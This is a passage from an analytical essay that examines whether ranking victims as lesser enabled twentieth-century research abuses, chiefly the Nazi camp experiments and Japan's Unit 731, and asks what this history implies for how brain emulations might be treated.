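# Research abuses against people classed as lesser, and the case of brain emulations

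## The claim, and the terms it depends on

During the twentieth century, doctors and scientists in several countries carried out harmful research on people who had not agreed to it or had no real chance to refuse. In five of the best-known programmes, researchers took their subjects from people whom the society around them ranked below others or had stripped of ordinary protection. German doctors under the Nazi regime experimented on camp prisoners and patients. Unit 731, a Japanese army unit, tested biological weapons on captives in occupied China. The US Public Health Service followed untreated syphilis in Black men at Tuskegee, Alabama, and researchers in a related American project in Guatemala deliberately exposed people to sexually transmitted infections. At Willowbrook, a New York state school for children with intellectual disabilities, physicians infected children with hepatitis.

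Many writers think the ranking made the abuse possible. Stern (2021), in *Cautions About Medicalized Dehumanization*, traces the Nazi medical crimes to dehumanization. She argues that it also let American health professionals treat some groups as undeserving of autonomy or rights. Her examples include Tuskegee and Willowbrook. The causal claim is that researchers abused these people because somebody had already placed them outside full moral concern.

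The forecast based on this history is that if engineers one day produce brain emulations and people call them "mere software", researchers might abuse them in the same way. A brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. People already draw a similar analogy in the debate about robots. *Robot Rights?* (2020) sets out the argument that people once defined slaves, women and foreigners as less than human, and that excluding machines repeats the habit. The paper rejects this argument on the grounds that social robots are cold and impersonal like any other machine, and that the proper concern is human welfare. That reply is less obviously right about a program made by copying a brain than about a talking appliance.

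The forecast could be wrong even if the historical account is accurate, because emulations may differ from the historical victims in some way that matters. But if the historical account is wrong, the forecast loses most of its support.

### What "lesser" can mean

Classing someone as lesser can mean giving them a legal position, such as prisoner, ward of the state or enemy captive; assigning them a supposed biological rank, by race or disability; or denying that they have moral status. It can also be just a word, as when staff at Unit 731 called their prisoners "logs" or researchers elsewhere spoke of "material".

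An entity has moral status if it matters, to some degree, for its own sake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*. Harming such an entity wrongs the entity itself, and not only its owner or relatives. Some philosophers hold that moral status comes in degrees. The highest degree, full moral status, brings a very strong presumption against killing a being, making it suffer or experimenting on it. *Moral Status* ties the idea to interests. Things can go well or badly for a being that has interests, and paintings and cars have none. A law against smashing a hospital's scanner therefore protects the hospital and gives the scanner no moral status. The same would be true of a law against deleting an emulation if the law's only purpose were to protect the company that owned the file.

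An invented case shows that the four meanings can apply separately. Dr Marsh runs a prison infirmary and wants to test a fever drug he knows is dangerous. Cole, a prisoner, went to Marsh's old university. Marsh likes him and thinks that giving him the drug would wrong him. Ines, the nurse, is a free citizen, but Marsh believes her people are of inferior stock. A man in the end bed has been unconscious for years. Marsh is sure that nobody can owe him anything any more, although he has a guardian. The orderlies call everyone in the beds "cargo", but one of them later reports Marsh to the authorities.

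Marsh gives the drug to Cole because Ines would go to the police and the guardian would notice. So he harms the man he respects most, and a historian who found only the word "cargo" in the infirmary's notes would probably draw the wrong conclusion.

Real cases rarely separate legal position from supposed biological rank. Stern, following Hannah Arendt, describes the Nazi regime as taking away its victims' legal and civil rights first and their right to exist afterwards. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 stripped German Jews of citizenship, but racial doctrine drove those laws, so that case alone cannot show which of the two caused the harm.

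Dehumanization overlaps with all this but is distinct. It means regarding or treating people as less than fully human, or as lacking a human mind. It can be open, as when people call others vermin, or subtle. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* (Brennan, Enock and colleagues, 2025) describes one much-studied subtle form, in which people credit another group with less of the emotions they think unique to humans, such as nostalgia or shame. *Dehumanization and mass violence* (Landry, Orr and Mere, 2022) divides the mind that people may deny to others into agency, the capacity to think and to act on purpose, and experience, the capacity to feel. The division matters for research because a doctor who thinks a patient can feel but not understand may not ask for consent, while one who thinks the patient understands but feels little pain may not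 give an anaesthetic. A person can also deny someone's moral status without dehumanizing them, for instance by holding that a murderer is fully human but has forfeited every moral claim.

### Four ways a classification can enable abuse

In the simplest case, the classification determines whom the researchers use as subjects. Good evidence would be a letter or protocol that explains why the team picked this group, or a record of the team passing over other people who would have been equally suitable. But a researcher with no view about the worth of confined people might still pick them for convenience, because they stay in one place and are available for follow-up examinations. Attributing the choice to the ranking therefore requires further evidence, such as a team using people of only one rank at an institution that held people of two.

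Loss of protection is the removal of the law, the guardian or the complaint that would have stopped the research. As Marsh and Cole show, it doesn't depend on what the researcher believes. Evidence of it would be a rule that covered other people but left these people out, or complaints that officials received and ignored. Safeguards on paper are weak evidence that people were protected. Stern describes the consent forms that Willowbrook's physicians gave parents as perfunctory and vague. She also notes that coercive American studies continued after the Nuremberg Code, the research principles that came out of the 1946–47 trial of Nazi doctors.

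A classification may also make the researcher notice the suffering less or mind it less. Evidence for this would include notes that leave out pain the same researcher recorded in other patients, or a refusal to give painkillers that could not have spoiled the data. Careful records of agony would suggest that the researcher saw the suffering and carried on anyway. Concealment also counts somewhat against this route, since people seldom hide what they see nothing wrong with, though they may hide it because others would object.

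Last, the classification can serve as an excuse. Researchers use it to justify the act to themselves or to others, often afterwards, in reports to superiors, published articles and courtroom defences. The typical sign is that the justification appears only after somebody has objected. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) describes an experiment in which psychologists tried to detect this process. Participants watched videos of perfectly humanlike robots. One group was told that the robots die from being used in dangerous conditions, another that they naturally deteriorate over time, and a control group only that they are indistinguishable from humans. The researchers predicted that the first group would deny that the robots could understand they were being harmed. They included the second group to rule out the mere mention of death as the cause.

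Much of the literature on dehumanization concerns massacre and genocide, and it needs adjustment before it applies to research. Research abuse is mostly instrumental harm, which is done as a means to another goal, such as data, and not because the victim is thought to deserve it. A physician who infects a child to study a virus is not punishing the child. A common criticism of the concept of dehumanization therefore has less force here. As Landry and colleagues describe it, killers often act because they credit their victims with evil intentions, and therefore with minds, and those who enjoy degrading people seem to know that their victims can feel it. Landry and colleagues themselves suggest that the denial of mind may matter in instrumental violence.

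### Why the order of events matters

A label that first appears after the abuse cannot have caused it, and several people have proposed that dehumanization can come in that order. Brennan and colleagues review the work of the sociologist Aliza Luft, who argues from Rwanda and the Holocaust that dehumanizing talk can follow violence and help perpetrators live with what they have done. They also review experiments by Castano and Giner-Sorolla, in which people who read that their own side had harmed another group then credited that group with less of the emotion that is uniquely human. Brennan's team looked for the same effect in three preregistered studies and did not find it. Dehumanization after the fact is therefore possible in any given case, but it should not be assumed.

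Applying the rule to a long programme means comparing the date of a label with the dates of particular decisions: to begin, to use these people, to withhold a treatment, to continue after a protest. The Tuskegee study ran for forty years. A word that staff coined in year five could not explain why the study began, but it might help explain why they continued in year six. Racism in Alabama was far older than the study, so it passes the test of timing automatically, but passing shows only that it could have been a cause.

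### What a brain emulation is

In *Can software suffer?* (2014), Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, describes the basic method of brain emulation as scanning a particular brain's structure in detail, building a software model of its physiology, and running the model on suitable hardware. If the model is faithful enough, its parts will affect one another in essentially the same way as the parts of the original brain did.

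*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in emulating a brain. While the animal or person is alive, researchers record how the neurons behave. After death they fix the brain chemically, destroy it by cutting it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and people correct its mistakes, which produces a wiring diagram. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and their connections and adjust them until the model reproduces the recorded activity. Finally they run the model, ideally in a simulated or robotic body that provides sights and sounds and carries out its movements. Nobody has done this for a human being; researchers have mapped about one cubic millimetre of human cortex at the necessary detail.

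A chatbot differs from an emulation in how it produces its outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only matches outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing their internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It learns the statistical patterns of the text and may imitate the writer very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory, or report that there was none, because it would contain a copy of whatever in the brain had stored it.

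None of this settles whether an emulation would feel anything, and Zanichelli's team deliberately leave consciousness aside. A subject of experience is a being for whom there is something it is like to exist, and who can therefore suffer. Researchers often use "sentience" for nearly the same idea. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a paper on a survey of public attitudes, defines sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, and notes that many people treat it as the main or only basis for moral concern.

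There is no serious doubt that the people in the five programmes could suffer, but there is doubt about whether an emulation could, and a person who calls it mere software might turn out to be right. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* lists likening people to machines or animals as one component of dehumanization. That comparison is false of a human being, but an emulation really would be software, in a way that no prisoner was ever a log. The dispute is over whether such software could suffer.

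### What each kind of evidence can show

Documents from the time are the best evidence of what researchers decided and why. Courtroom testimony is weaker evidence of motive, because defendants facing severe punishment have reason to offer excuses rather than their real reasons. At the Nuremberg doctors' trial, by Stern's count, seven of the 23 defendants received death sentences.

Comparing cases can separate causes that occur together in a single case, by finding people who had the same legal position but different supposed ranks. But all five programmes were chosen because something terrible happened in them. The comparison therefore leaves out researchers who had low-ranked people within reach and left them alone, as well as abuses of people whom nobody ranked low. Henry Beecher's 1966 article on 22 ethically doubtful American studies, which Stern cites, is one place to look for such abuses.

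A laboratory experiment can show that one thing causes another because the experimenter assigns people to conditions, but it does so on a small scale. In the first of Brennan's studies, 252 British adults read either about residents of Lagos harmed by climate change or about the residents' ordinary lives, and used 0-to-100 sliders to indicate which emotions those residents typically feel. The participants did not have to consider a patient, a career or a superior officer when they answered.

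Text analysis is good at showing when language changed. Landry and colleagues counted words for mental states in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda. In passages about Jews, words for feeling became rarer in the years before July 1941, which they treat as the start of the Holocaust, and words for thinking and planning were more common afterwards. But the writers were propagandists rather than doctors, and only 58 of the 210 months covered had enough text to count.

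Surveys of what people say about artificial minds today are a poor guide to what a laboratory would do with an emulation it owned and needed results from.

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that two beings can differ in moral status only if they differ in some relevant way, and that only psychological and social differences are directly relevant. If they are right, running on a chip is not in itself a reason for a being to have lower moral status. Their argument is about what such beings are owed, and does not show whether the people in charge of the chip would agree.

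## Nazi experiments on prisoners and patients

Most public knowledge of these experiments comes from the Nuremberg Medical Trial, at which an American court tried 20 doctors and three officials after the war. According to Military Tribunal I's *Judgment*, the court heard 85 witnesses and received 1,471 documents. Some of the documents were letters that the experimenters and their superiors wrote at the time.

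For decades nobody knew how many victims there had been. The first German compensation scheme, in 1951, assumed a few hundred survivors. In *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism*, Weindling, von Villiez and colleagues (2016) tried to identify every victim by name. They collected names from camp records, court files, interviews with survivors and several thousand compensation claims, then linked the entries that belonged to the same person to avoid counting anyone twice. Father Leon Michałowski, for example, appears in the malaria research of August 1942 and again in the freezing experiments that October. About 1,000 cards from the malaria research at Dachau, a concentration camp near Munich, escaped destruction because Eugène Ost, a prisoner who worked as an assistant there, kept them back.

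The team treated a victim as confirmed if a reliable source, such as an experimental record, named him or her. They list 15,754 confirmed victims, or 27,759 including claims they could not yet confirm. Of the confirmed victims, 383 died from the experimental procedures. Another 781 died afterwards. Some died of causes such as injuries, and camp staff killed others, in some cases for fear that they would testify. A further 2,956 were already dead when researchers used their bodies, and many of these had been executed or killed as psychiatric patients. Contrary to the impression that the most notorious experiments give, most confirmed victims (the remaining 11,634) survived, often with severe injuries.

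### Who the victims were

Weindling and colleagues record 20% of the confirmed victims as Jewish, 2% as Roma and Sinti, and the other 78% as "unknown or other". The largest known national groups are Poles (2,737), Germans (2,254) and Soviet citizens (1,022). The nationality of 6,054 people is unknown.

The 20% figure is weak evidence that race mattered little, because "unknown or other" includes both people whose religion is on file, such as Polish Catholics, and people about whom hardly anything is recorded. If many of the unknowns were Jewish, the true share is far higher than a fifth. Even with a complete list, one would also need to know who was in the camps and asylums at the time. At a camp where Jews made up a fifth of the subjects, that share would suggest deliberate selection if they were a twentieth of the prisoners, and something like the reverse if they were half.

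The figure also depends on what counts as an experiment. The team left out at least 21,498 Roma and Sinti whom racial anthropologists had investigated. Adding them to the confirmed victims would make Roma and Sinti more than half of the total.

Weindling and colleagues find that the research changed over time. Before the war there were scattered studies connected with eugenics, including some on mixed-race adolescents whom the state had sterilised. From 1942 the research grew quickly, much of it on military problems such as cold, altitude and infectious disease. Racial priorities became increasingly prominent from November 1942. They cite the X-ray sterilisation of Jews at Auschwitz as an example, and Jews made up a higher proportion of the victims in 1943.

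In July 1942, Heinrich Himmler, head of the SS, which ran the camps, promised a doctor named Carl Clauberg the use of Auschwitz, according to Military Tribunal I. The meeting was about Jewish women, and Clauberg was to find a way to sterilise people without their knowledge. Two weeks earlier, an official named Viktor Brack had written to Himmler about the two to three million European Jews Brack thought fit to work. The regime wanted their labour but did not want them to have children. The racial ranking determined who the subjects would be and was also the reason for the research.

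### Rankings and rules that came first

In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche published a short book arguing that the law should permit the killing of "life unworthy of life", by which they chiefly meant incurably ill people and people with severe mental disabilities. The book's connection with the research is indirect, because it did not deal with experiments.

The Nazi government began with sterilisation. A 1933 law set up special courts that could order it for people with supposedly hereditary conditions, including "feeble-mindedness", epilepsy and alcoholism. Stern gives an estimate of 400,000 people sterilised over the next decade. On 1 September 1939 Hitler signed a secret order allowing selected doctors to grant a "mercy death" to patients they judged incurable. According to Military Tribunal I, the heads of mental institutions filled in a questionnaire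 on each inmate, experts at the Interior Ministry marked the forms, and a transport company took the chosen patients to be gassed. No German law authorised the killings. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum describes the victims as people whom doctors deemed "unworthy of life", a phrase close to Binding and Hoche's.

Researchers then took brains and other body parts from the dead. The ranking determined who became a subject, but mostly through officials, who had marked the patients for death before scientists used their remains. The killing could also disrupt research. Weindling's team mention Georg Schaltenbrand, a neurologist studying whether multiple sclerosis could be transmitted. He complained that his subjects kept being moved to other institutions, where many died in the killing programme.

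Using concentration camp prisoners, by contrast, did not require anyone to believe that their lives were worthless. Many prisoners were foreigners whom the SS held, in the tribunal's words, "without so much as a semblance of trial", and Himmler controlled access to them. An order of May 1944 required his personal approval for every camp experiment, along with a technical opinion from his physician, the surgeon Karl Gebhardt. This was a form of review, but Gebhardt had himself carried out experimental operations on prisoners.

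Germany also had rules for research on human beings that were strict for their time. They followed a disaster in Lübeck in 1929–30, when 251 newborns received an oral tuberculosis vaccine and 72 died of tuberculosis. White (2020), in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, credits Julius Moses, a doctor who had attacked what he called "experimental mania", with drafting the rules. After a debate in parliament and the press, the government issued them as a circular on 28 February 1931. They stayed in force until 1945, according to the introduction to the Reich Minister of the Interior's *German Guidelines on Human Experimentation* (1931). A new treatment required the informed consent of the patient or a legal representative, except in an emergency. Research that offered the subject no treatment was "under no circumstances permissible without consent", as worded in the New World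 Encyclopedia's *Doctors' Trial*.

White says the rules applied to everyone in Germany, so a missing rule cannot explain what happened. But a rule protects people only if somebody invokes it. The Lübeck babies had parents, and newspapers and a parliament could take up their case. A prisoner in Dachau had nobody outside the camp who could make a doctor obey the circular.

### The pressure chamber and the ice tank at Dachau

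In May 1941 Sigmund Rascher, a young German air force doctor, was taking a course in Munich on high-altitude flight. British fighters could fly somewhat higher than German ones, and the air force wanted to know how very thin air affects pilots. In *Letter from Dr. Rascher to Himmler*, Rascher (1941) explained that the tests were dangerous, that nobody volunteered and that monkeys "offer entirely different test-conditions". He asked whether Himmler could supply "two or three professional criminals", who he said might die, and added that "feeble-minded" people could also be used.

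Rascher's remark about monkeys shows that he wanted prisoners because their lungs and hearts would respond like a German pilot's. However he ranked their worth, the experiment made sense only if their bodies worked like those of the men it was meant to save.

His vocabulary is harder to interpret. In this translation he regrets the lack of tests with "human material". Another translation, which prosecutors used at Nuremberg and the Mazal Library reproduces, has "experiments on human beings" in the same place. Whether a historian finds a dehumanizing term here therefore depends on which English version they read.

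Himmler's office agreed within about a week, going by the date archivists assign to the reply in Harvard Law School Library's *Letter to Sigmund Rascher*. The rest of this account comes from Military Tribunal I. Later that summer Georg Weltz, who ran an air force research institute in Munich, got approval to study how to rescue airmen at high altitude. He looked for volunteers in several places but found none. His assistant Rascher then suggested Dachau. Himmler agreed to the use of prisoners condemned to death, provided that Rascher took part. Weltz brought in Siegfried Ruff, the leading German specialist, and Ruff's assistant Hans Romberg.

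All three later testified that they had agreed because the men would be condemned criminals who would receive clemency if they lived. But a witness told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that Himmler's letter promised such a man only a pardon "to concentration camp for life". Even that may have depended on nationality, since the court heard that Rascher later inquired specifically about the Poles and Russians who survived, according to the transcript held by the Harvard Law School Library.

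The team moved a mobile low-pressure chamber from Berlin to Dachau and began the experiments on 22 February 1942. They shut a prisoner inside and pumped out air until the pressure matched a chosen altitude, up to 68,000 feet. The tribunal found that they had used two groups of prisoners. One was a group of 10 to 15 men, most or all of them German criminals, who lived together, ate well and came to no harm. The other was a group of 150 to 200 prisoners whom the experimenters picked at random from the camp, without their permission. Some 70 or 80 of them died.

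The Germans were safe while the others died in the same chamber, but this does not cleanly test the ranking because the two groups also differed in other ways. Ruff and Romberg claimed that they had worked only with the German group, on the problem of rescue, and that Rascher had separately used the other to find the limits of human endurance. The prosecution replied that Romberg had been at the chamber during at least three deaths and had carried on. The judges called the question close and acquitted Ruff, Romberg and Weltz. If the defendants' account is true, the deaths resulted from Rascher's purpose at least as much as from the victims' nationality. Picking people at random also would not have singled out a particular race.

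Rascher did sometimes record who his subjects were. In a letter of 11 May 1942, which the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Medical Experiments* reproduces, he told Himmler that for certain tests he had used "Jewish criminals who had committed race pollution". "Race pollution" meant sexual relations between Jews and people classed as Aryan, which the Nuremberg Laws had made a crime, so these men were criminals only because of the racial ranking. Some of them died, and Rascher described their hearts and brains in detail.

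The freezing experiments began in about August 1942. Birkbeck's *War experiments* explains that they were meant to find out how to treat airmen who had come down in the sea. The doctors kept prisoners in a tank of ice water for up to three hours and then tried different ways of warming the survivors. In another series they left people naked outdoors for hours in freezing weather. After the official programme ended, Rascher killed more prisoners. He wanted autopsy findings for a conference and for the thesis that would qualify him as a university lecturer, according to the Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte, a Bavarian history institute.

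### The operations at Ravensbrück

From July 1942 to August 1943, Gebhardt and the doctors Fritz Fischer and Herta Oberheuser ran experiments at Ravensbrück, a camp mainly for women, to test whether sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, would stop infection in battlefield wounds. Gebhardt also had a personal reason. In May 1942 he had treated Reinhard Heydrich, a senior SS leader who was dying of wounds in Prague, and Hitler's own doctor had recommended a different treatment. Military Tribunal I concluded that Gebhardt had sought out the experiments to show that his surgery was better.

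Gebhardt began with 15 male prisoners and went on to 60 Polish women, in five groups of 12. The doctors cut the women and put bacteria into the wounds. The first infections were too mild to test the drugs, so the doctors made the wounds worse. According to the indictment, which the court found substantially proved, they tied off blood vessels and forced wood shavings and ground glass into the cuts. They then treated the infections with sulfanilamide and other drugs and compared the results. Gebhardt admitted three deaths, and the judges found that there were at least five. Surgeons also used women from the same group to study how bone heals. They broke the women's legs, removed pieces of bone and, in at least one case, cut into the same woman's bones six times.

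The women protested aloud and in writing, and said they would rather die than go on. The protests had no effect, even though the doctors cannot have believed that the women did not understand or did not object.

In May 1943 Gebhardt and Fischer reported on the work to a meeting of the armed forces' consulting physicians in Berlin. They said they had deliberately infected 75 people, three of whom had died, and the judges were convinced that they also identified the subjects as camp prisoners. Karl Brandt, one of the most powerful medical officials in Germany, attended, and the court found no sign that he objected or asked about consent.

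### The defences, and the Nuremberg Code

Gebhardt mainly argued that the women belonged to the Polish resistance, had already been sentenced to death and would have died anyway. According to the transcript published by the Mazal Library, the prosecution answered that there was no proof that a single death sentence had been reduced, and that at least six of the women were executed after the operations. The judges found that the women had never had a trial, and that Gebhardt would have learned this if he had asked them. They added that even real death sentences would not have helped him, because the laws of war may sometimes allow the execution of a resistance fighter but never allow punishing her by maiming or torture.

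A broader version of the argument was that a state may order experiments on condemned prisoners without their consent. Military Tribunal I declined to decide whether a state could do this to its own citizens, and held only that it could not do it to foreigners. That was enough to convict, but the reasoning gives less protection to a German psychiatric patient than to a Polish prisoner.

Gebhardt also said that he had acted as a soldier under orders. The court replied that he had asked for the assignment and that orders could at most have reduced his sentence, and it sentenced him to death.

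Himmler used the war to justify the experiments well before the Nuremberg trial. In October 1942 he wrote to Rascher that people who still rejected them, and preferred to let brave German soldiers die, were guilty of treason. The letter, printed by the Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte, is also evidence that some people in Germany did reject the experiments. The judges at Nuremberg accepted that they had been part of the war effort but did not accept this as a defence, because the laws and customs of war forbade the experiments.

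Defence lawyers also pointed to research on prisoners in the United States, including malaria experiments at an Illinois penitentiary. The comparison was awkward for an American court. The judges answered in general terms that some experiments on human beings are acceptable, but that these failed the first test, consent. None of the subjects in the cases before them had agreed to take part or been free to withdraw. The judgment left open the fair question of how free American convicts were to refuse.

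Several doctors argued that no law or statement had ever distinguished legal from illegal experiments, but Germany's circular of 1931 had done so. According to White, Leo Alexander, an American doctor helping the prosecution, wrote a memorandum in April 1947 with six conditions for legitimate research. The judges expanded them to ten, which became known as the Nuremberg Code. It begins by making the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must know the risks and be able to stop. Suffering must be no greater than necessary, and nobody may begin an experiment expecting it to kill or disable, except perhaps where the experimenters are also subjects. Each researcher has a personal duty to make sure the consent is real. White points out that the Code had no standing in American civil law.

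### What the ranking contributed

Loss of protection is the route with the most support, and it explains some victims whom racial doctrine can't. Weindling and colleagues found that researchers at the Sachsenhausen camp tested amphetamines on British commandos who had been captured in Norway and were later executed. They also found a Swiss conscientious objector among the subjects of the Dachau malaria research. The Nazis did not regard the British or the Swiss as biologically inferior. Like the Polish women, these men were in SS custody, where no outsider could intervene. Weltz's search for volunteers also supports this explanation. Outside the camps he was still asking for consent, and he stopped once he had access to people who could not refuse.

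The ranking still mattered, because it was often the reason people were in a camp in the first place. There is also reasonable evidence that it affected the choice of subjects, though more of it comes from the men who supplied prisoners than from the doctors who requested them. In June 1943 the chief SS doctor, Ernst Grawitz, asked Himmler for eight condemned prisoners for research on infectious jaundice in which he expected deaths. His request, as the tribunal reports it, did not specify a race. Himmler sent eight Jews of the Polish resistance from Auschwitz to Sachsenhausen. According to a statement from the later case against Oswald Pohl, the SS official who allocated prisoners, Himmler's racial policies meant using non-Germans in preference to Germans. The statement is quoted in the pages held by the Mazal Library. Himmler's adjutant said in an affidavit that orders for subjects usually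 specified certain groups. The ranking was decisive in the sterilisation research but much less so in Rascher's first request.

There is little sign that ranking their subjects as lesser dulled the doctors' perception of suffering. Whatever caused the shift in propaganda that Landry and colleagues measured, Rascher knew quite well what his subjects felt. In February 1943 he asked Himmler to let him continue the freezing tests at Auschwitz. He wrote that it was colder there and that the camp was larger, so the prisoners, who tended to scream, would attract less attention. Gerhard Rose, an expert on tropical diseases, seems to have opposed the experiments vigorously at first and later took part in them. Both men noticed the suffering, but it is harder to say whether they minded it less than they would have in other patients. The court found that all the experiments involved needless suffering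 and few precautions, which could equally be because the doctors did not mind the suffering or because nobody was there to insist on more care.

The common excuse was that the victims were "condemned criminals", a label about their legal position. At Dachau the label was used before the experiments began. Rascher asked for criminals nine months before the first test, and if Weltz, Ruff and Romberg told the truth, the label helped persuade them to take part. At Ravensbrück Gebhardt relied on it without ever checking that it was true. None of the defences that the court answered at length claimed that the victims were less than human, though a defendant facing American judges would have had good reason to avoid that argument.

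## Unit 731 and the prisoners called "logs"

The Japanese army built a prison for its researchers and had the military police supply it with prisoners, whereas German doctors took their subjects from people the regime had already locked up. Shiro Ishii, an army doctor who wanted Japan to have biological weapons, organised the work. Tsuchiya (2006), in *The Imperial Japanese Medical Atrocities and Its Enduring Legacy*, writes that Ishii also wanted a national network of laboratories that could use human beings freely.

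Japan seized Manchuria, in north-east China, in 1931 and set up a puppet state there called Manchukuo. Ishii opened a secret prison laboratory in Beiyinhe, a village south of the city of Harbin, and human experiments probably began there in the autumn of 1933. *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi, 2005) describes this as a feasibility study to find out whether the army could experiment on people in Manchuria and whether the results would be useful. The doctors all worked under false names. After 16 prisoners escaped in 1934, Ishii moved to a much larger site at Pingfang, just outside Harbin. His organisation became an official army unit in 1936 and later received the number 731.

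### How the captives were supplied

In September 1932 Manchukuo passed two laws against rebels and robbers. They allowed a commander on the spot to order the execution without trial of captured "bandits", the usual Japanese word for anyone in the armed resistance (Suenaga 2021, *Bodies in the Service of the Japanese Empire*). Ishii's first subjects were in the same position. Most were Chinese, with some Soviets, Mongolians and Koreans. The military police had arrested them as spies or resisters and meant to execute them, but Ishii and his colleagues thought it better to experiment on them first.

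The army later turned this into a procedure called "special transfer" (*tokui atsukai*), by which the military police sent 400 to 600 captives to Unit 731 every year. Tsuchiya takes the figure from the testimony of Kiyoshi Kawashima, who had headed a division of the unit. Kawashima also said that its prisons usually held 200 to 300 people, including some women and children. If his figures are right, prisoners lived there for an average of four to nine months.

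The men who arranged transfers to the unit did not need to see what happened there. Harris's *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era* quotes a former military police officer who recalled an order to send four arrested men to the unit. He said he had no sense of taking part in a killing because "I only filed the papers and sent the men".

Tsuchiya contrasts special transfer, which existed to supply subjects, with the Nazi system, in which trains carried people to the camps for genocide and experimenters then drew on whoever was there. The contrast is broadly right, although Himmler did send eight prisoners from Auschwitz specifically for the jaundice research. It matters because the Japanese researchers justified themselves by saying that the captives would have died anyway. That may have been true of the first prisoners at Beiyinhe, but once the police were choosing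 people because a laboratory needed them, some captives may have died only because of that demand. Harris reports that even at Beiyinhe the researchers turned to the general prison population when political prisoners ran short.

### How many people died

The usual figure for deaths at Unit 731 between 1940 and 1945 is at least 3,000. It comes from the Soviet Union's trial of 12 captured Japanese servicemen in Khabarovsk in December 1949. The Soviet Union published the proceedings as *Materials on the Trial of Former Servicemen of the Japanese Army* (1950). Six hundred prisoners arriving each year for five years would total exactly 3,000, so the figure may be an estimate based on arrivals rather than a count of deaths.

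The trial is an imperfect source. The judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers were all from the Soviet side, no foreign reporters attended, and the United States dismissed the proceedings as communist propaganda. But Tsuchiya points out that the testimony matches a 1947 report by an American investigator, N. H. Fell. Fell described tests in which the unit tied prisoners to stakes and exploded anthrax bombs near them. The prisoners wore helmets and body armour, presumably so they would live long enough to fall ill.

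The army destroyed its records when it fled in August 1945, so little survives on paper. Tsuneishi has counted 850 deaths up to July 1943, using an American report and a list of specimens that one of the unit's pathologists took home to Japan. The largest groups died of plague, cholera and epidemic haemorrhagic fever, and 30 of the deaths were suicides. The count is a minimum because it leaves out the bomb tests and the last two years of the war.

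Some estimates are higher partly because they cover more deaths. The 3,000 does not include people who died before 1940 or at the sister units in other Chinese cities. *Human Experimentation at Unit 731*, a page from the advocacy group Pacific Atrocities Education, credits Harris with an estimate of at least 10,000 to 12,000 prisoners. Totals in the hundreds of thousands count people killed by germ warfare rather than prisoners. *Russia-Japan/Germ Warfare/Experts* (2025), from the Chinese state outlet CCTV+, gives more than 300,000 such deaths in China. Those totals are harder to check. When Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on the city of Ningbo in October 1940, 106 people died, and two local researchers later traced them all by name. Tsuneishi describes that attack as the deadliest in a series of such air attacks on Chinese cities in 1940 and 1941.

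### "Logs", numbers and "living material"

Staff at Pingfang called the prisoners *maruta*, which means "logs", and identified them only by number. The word was in general use, including among researchers. Yoshio Shinozuka, a former junior assistant, still wrote in 2004 of the special prison for "Maruta". Harris quotes one veteran who said that the logs "were there for experimental purposes" and that he took pride in the work.

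According to a popular story, staff began calling the prisoners "logs" as a joke, because the army had told local people that it was building a sawmill. Harris repeats the cover story and says that the researchers kept using the image among themselves. He cites several sources for their use of the word but none in his sentence about the sawmill, so the story is plausible but not well attested.

If the story is true, the word is no older than the Pingfang site, where construction began in about 1935. By then, Ishii's men had been experimenting on prisoners at Beiyinhe for roughly two years, so the word cannot have led them to start. It could still have influenced those who joined later. A Russian expert, Stanislav Slivko, told CCTV+ that the Khabarovsk defendants said they had been taught to treat the subjects as logs and not as human beings. The defendants had good reason to blame their superiors,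 but if new staff did learn the word in training, they learned it before they took part in the experiments.

Similar language appeared outside Unit 731. Early in 1941 Kazuharu Tanimura, a surgeon at the army hospital in Datong, led an expedition into Inner Mongolia to study frostbite and battlefield surgery. He took eight Chinese captives, whom he called "living material" in his report and numbered from 1 to 8. According to Tsuchiya's account of the report, the team performed an intestinal bypass on No. 1 and amputated No. 3's left leg at the thigh. They shot No. 8, then practised a transfusion and a windpipe operation on him. At dawn on 6 February they exposed six of the men to the cold, some in wet socks or gloves, others drunk or hungry. They also tried transfusions of sheep's blood and of blood from a corpse. By the end they had either shot each man or dissected him alive.

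The same report gives the captives' names, the programme of a memorial service for them and Tanimura's condolences. The list of names is better evidence that he thought of them as people than the service is, because people also hold ceremonies for animals. Even so, Tanimura was mourning, at least formally, the men he had numbered as material. These parts of the report make it hard to believe that he had stopped thinking of them as people, though a historian who had only the surgical log would probably conclude that he had.

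### The "ape" papers and what the researchers hid

In 1944 Shiro Kasahara, Masaji Kitano (then commander of Unit 731) and others published a paper on the cause of epidemic haemorrhagic fever, which damages the kidneys. They wrote that they ground up 203 mites in salt water and injected the mixture into the thigh of an "ape". On the nineteenth day its temperature reached 39.4°C. They injected its blood into a second ape, which also became feverish, and at autopsy they found the typical kidney damage. They also described what autopsies showed "in the most feverish period" of the disease.

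Tsuchiya argues that these subjects were people. 39.4°C is a fever in a human but normal in an ape, and the same researchers noted in another paper that the disease does not give apes a fever. He adds that a corpse has no fever, so the team must have cut the subject open alive. Kasahara later admitted that he and his colleagues had carried out deadly experiments.

The argument from temperature works if "ape" here means a monkey, as it probably does, because monkeys run hotter than people. A chimpanzee's normal temperature is close to ours. The inference to vivisection is less secure, because the team could have killed the subject a few minutes earlier. Either way, someone chose the time of death to suit the research.

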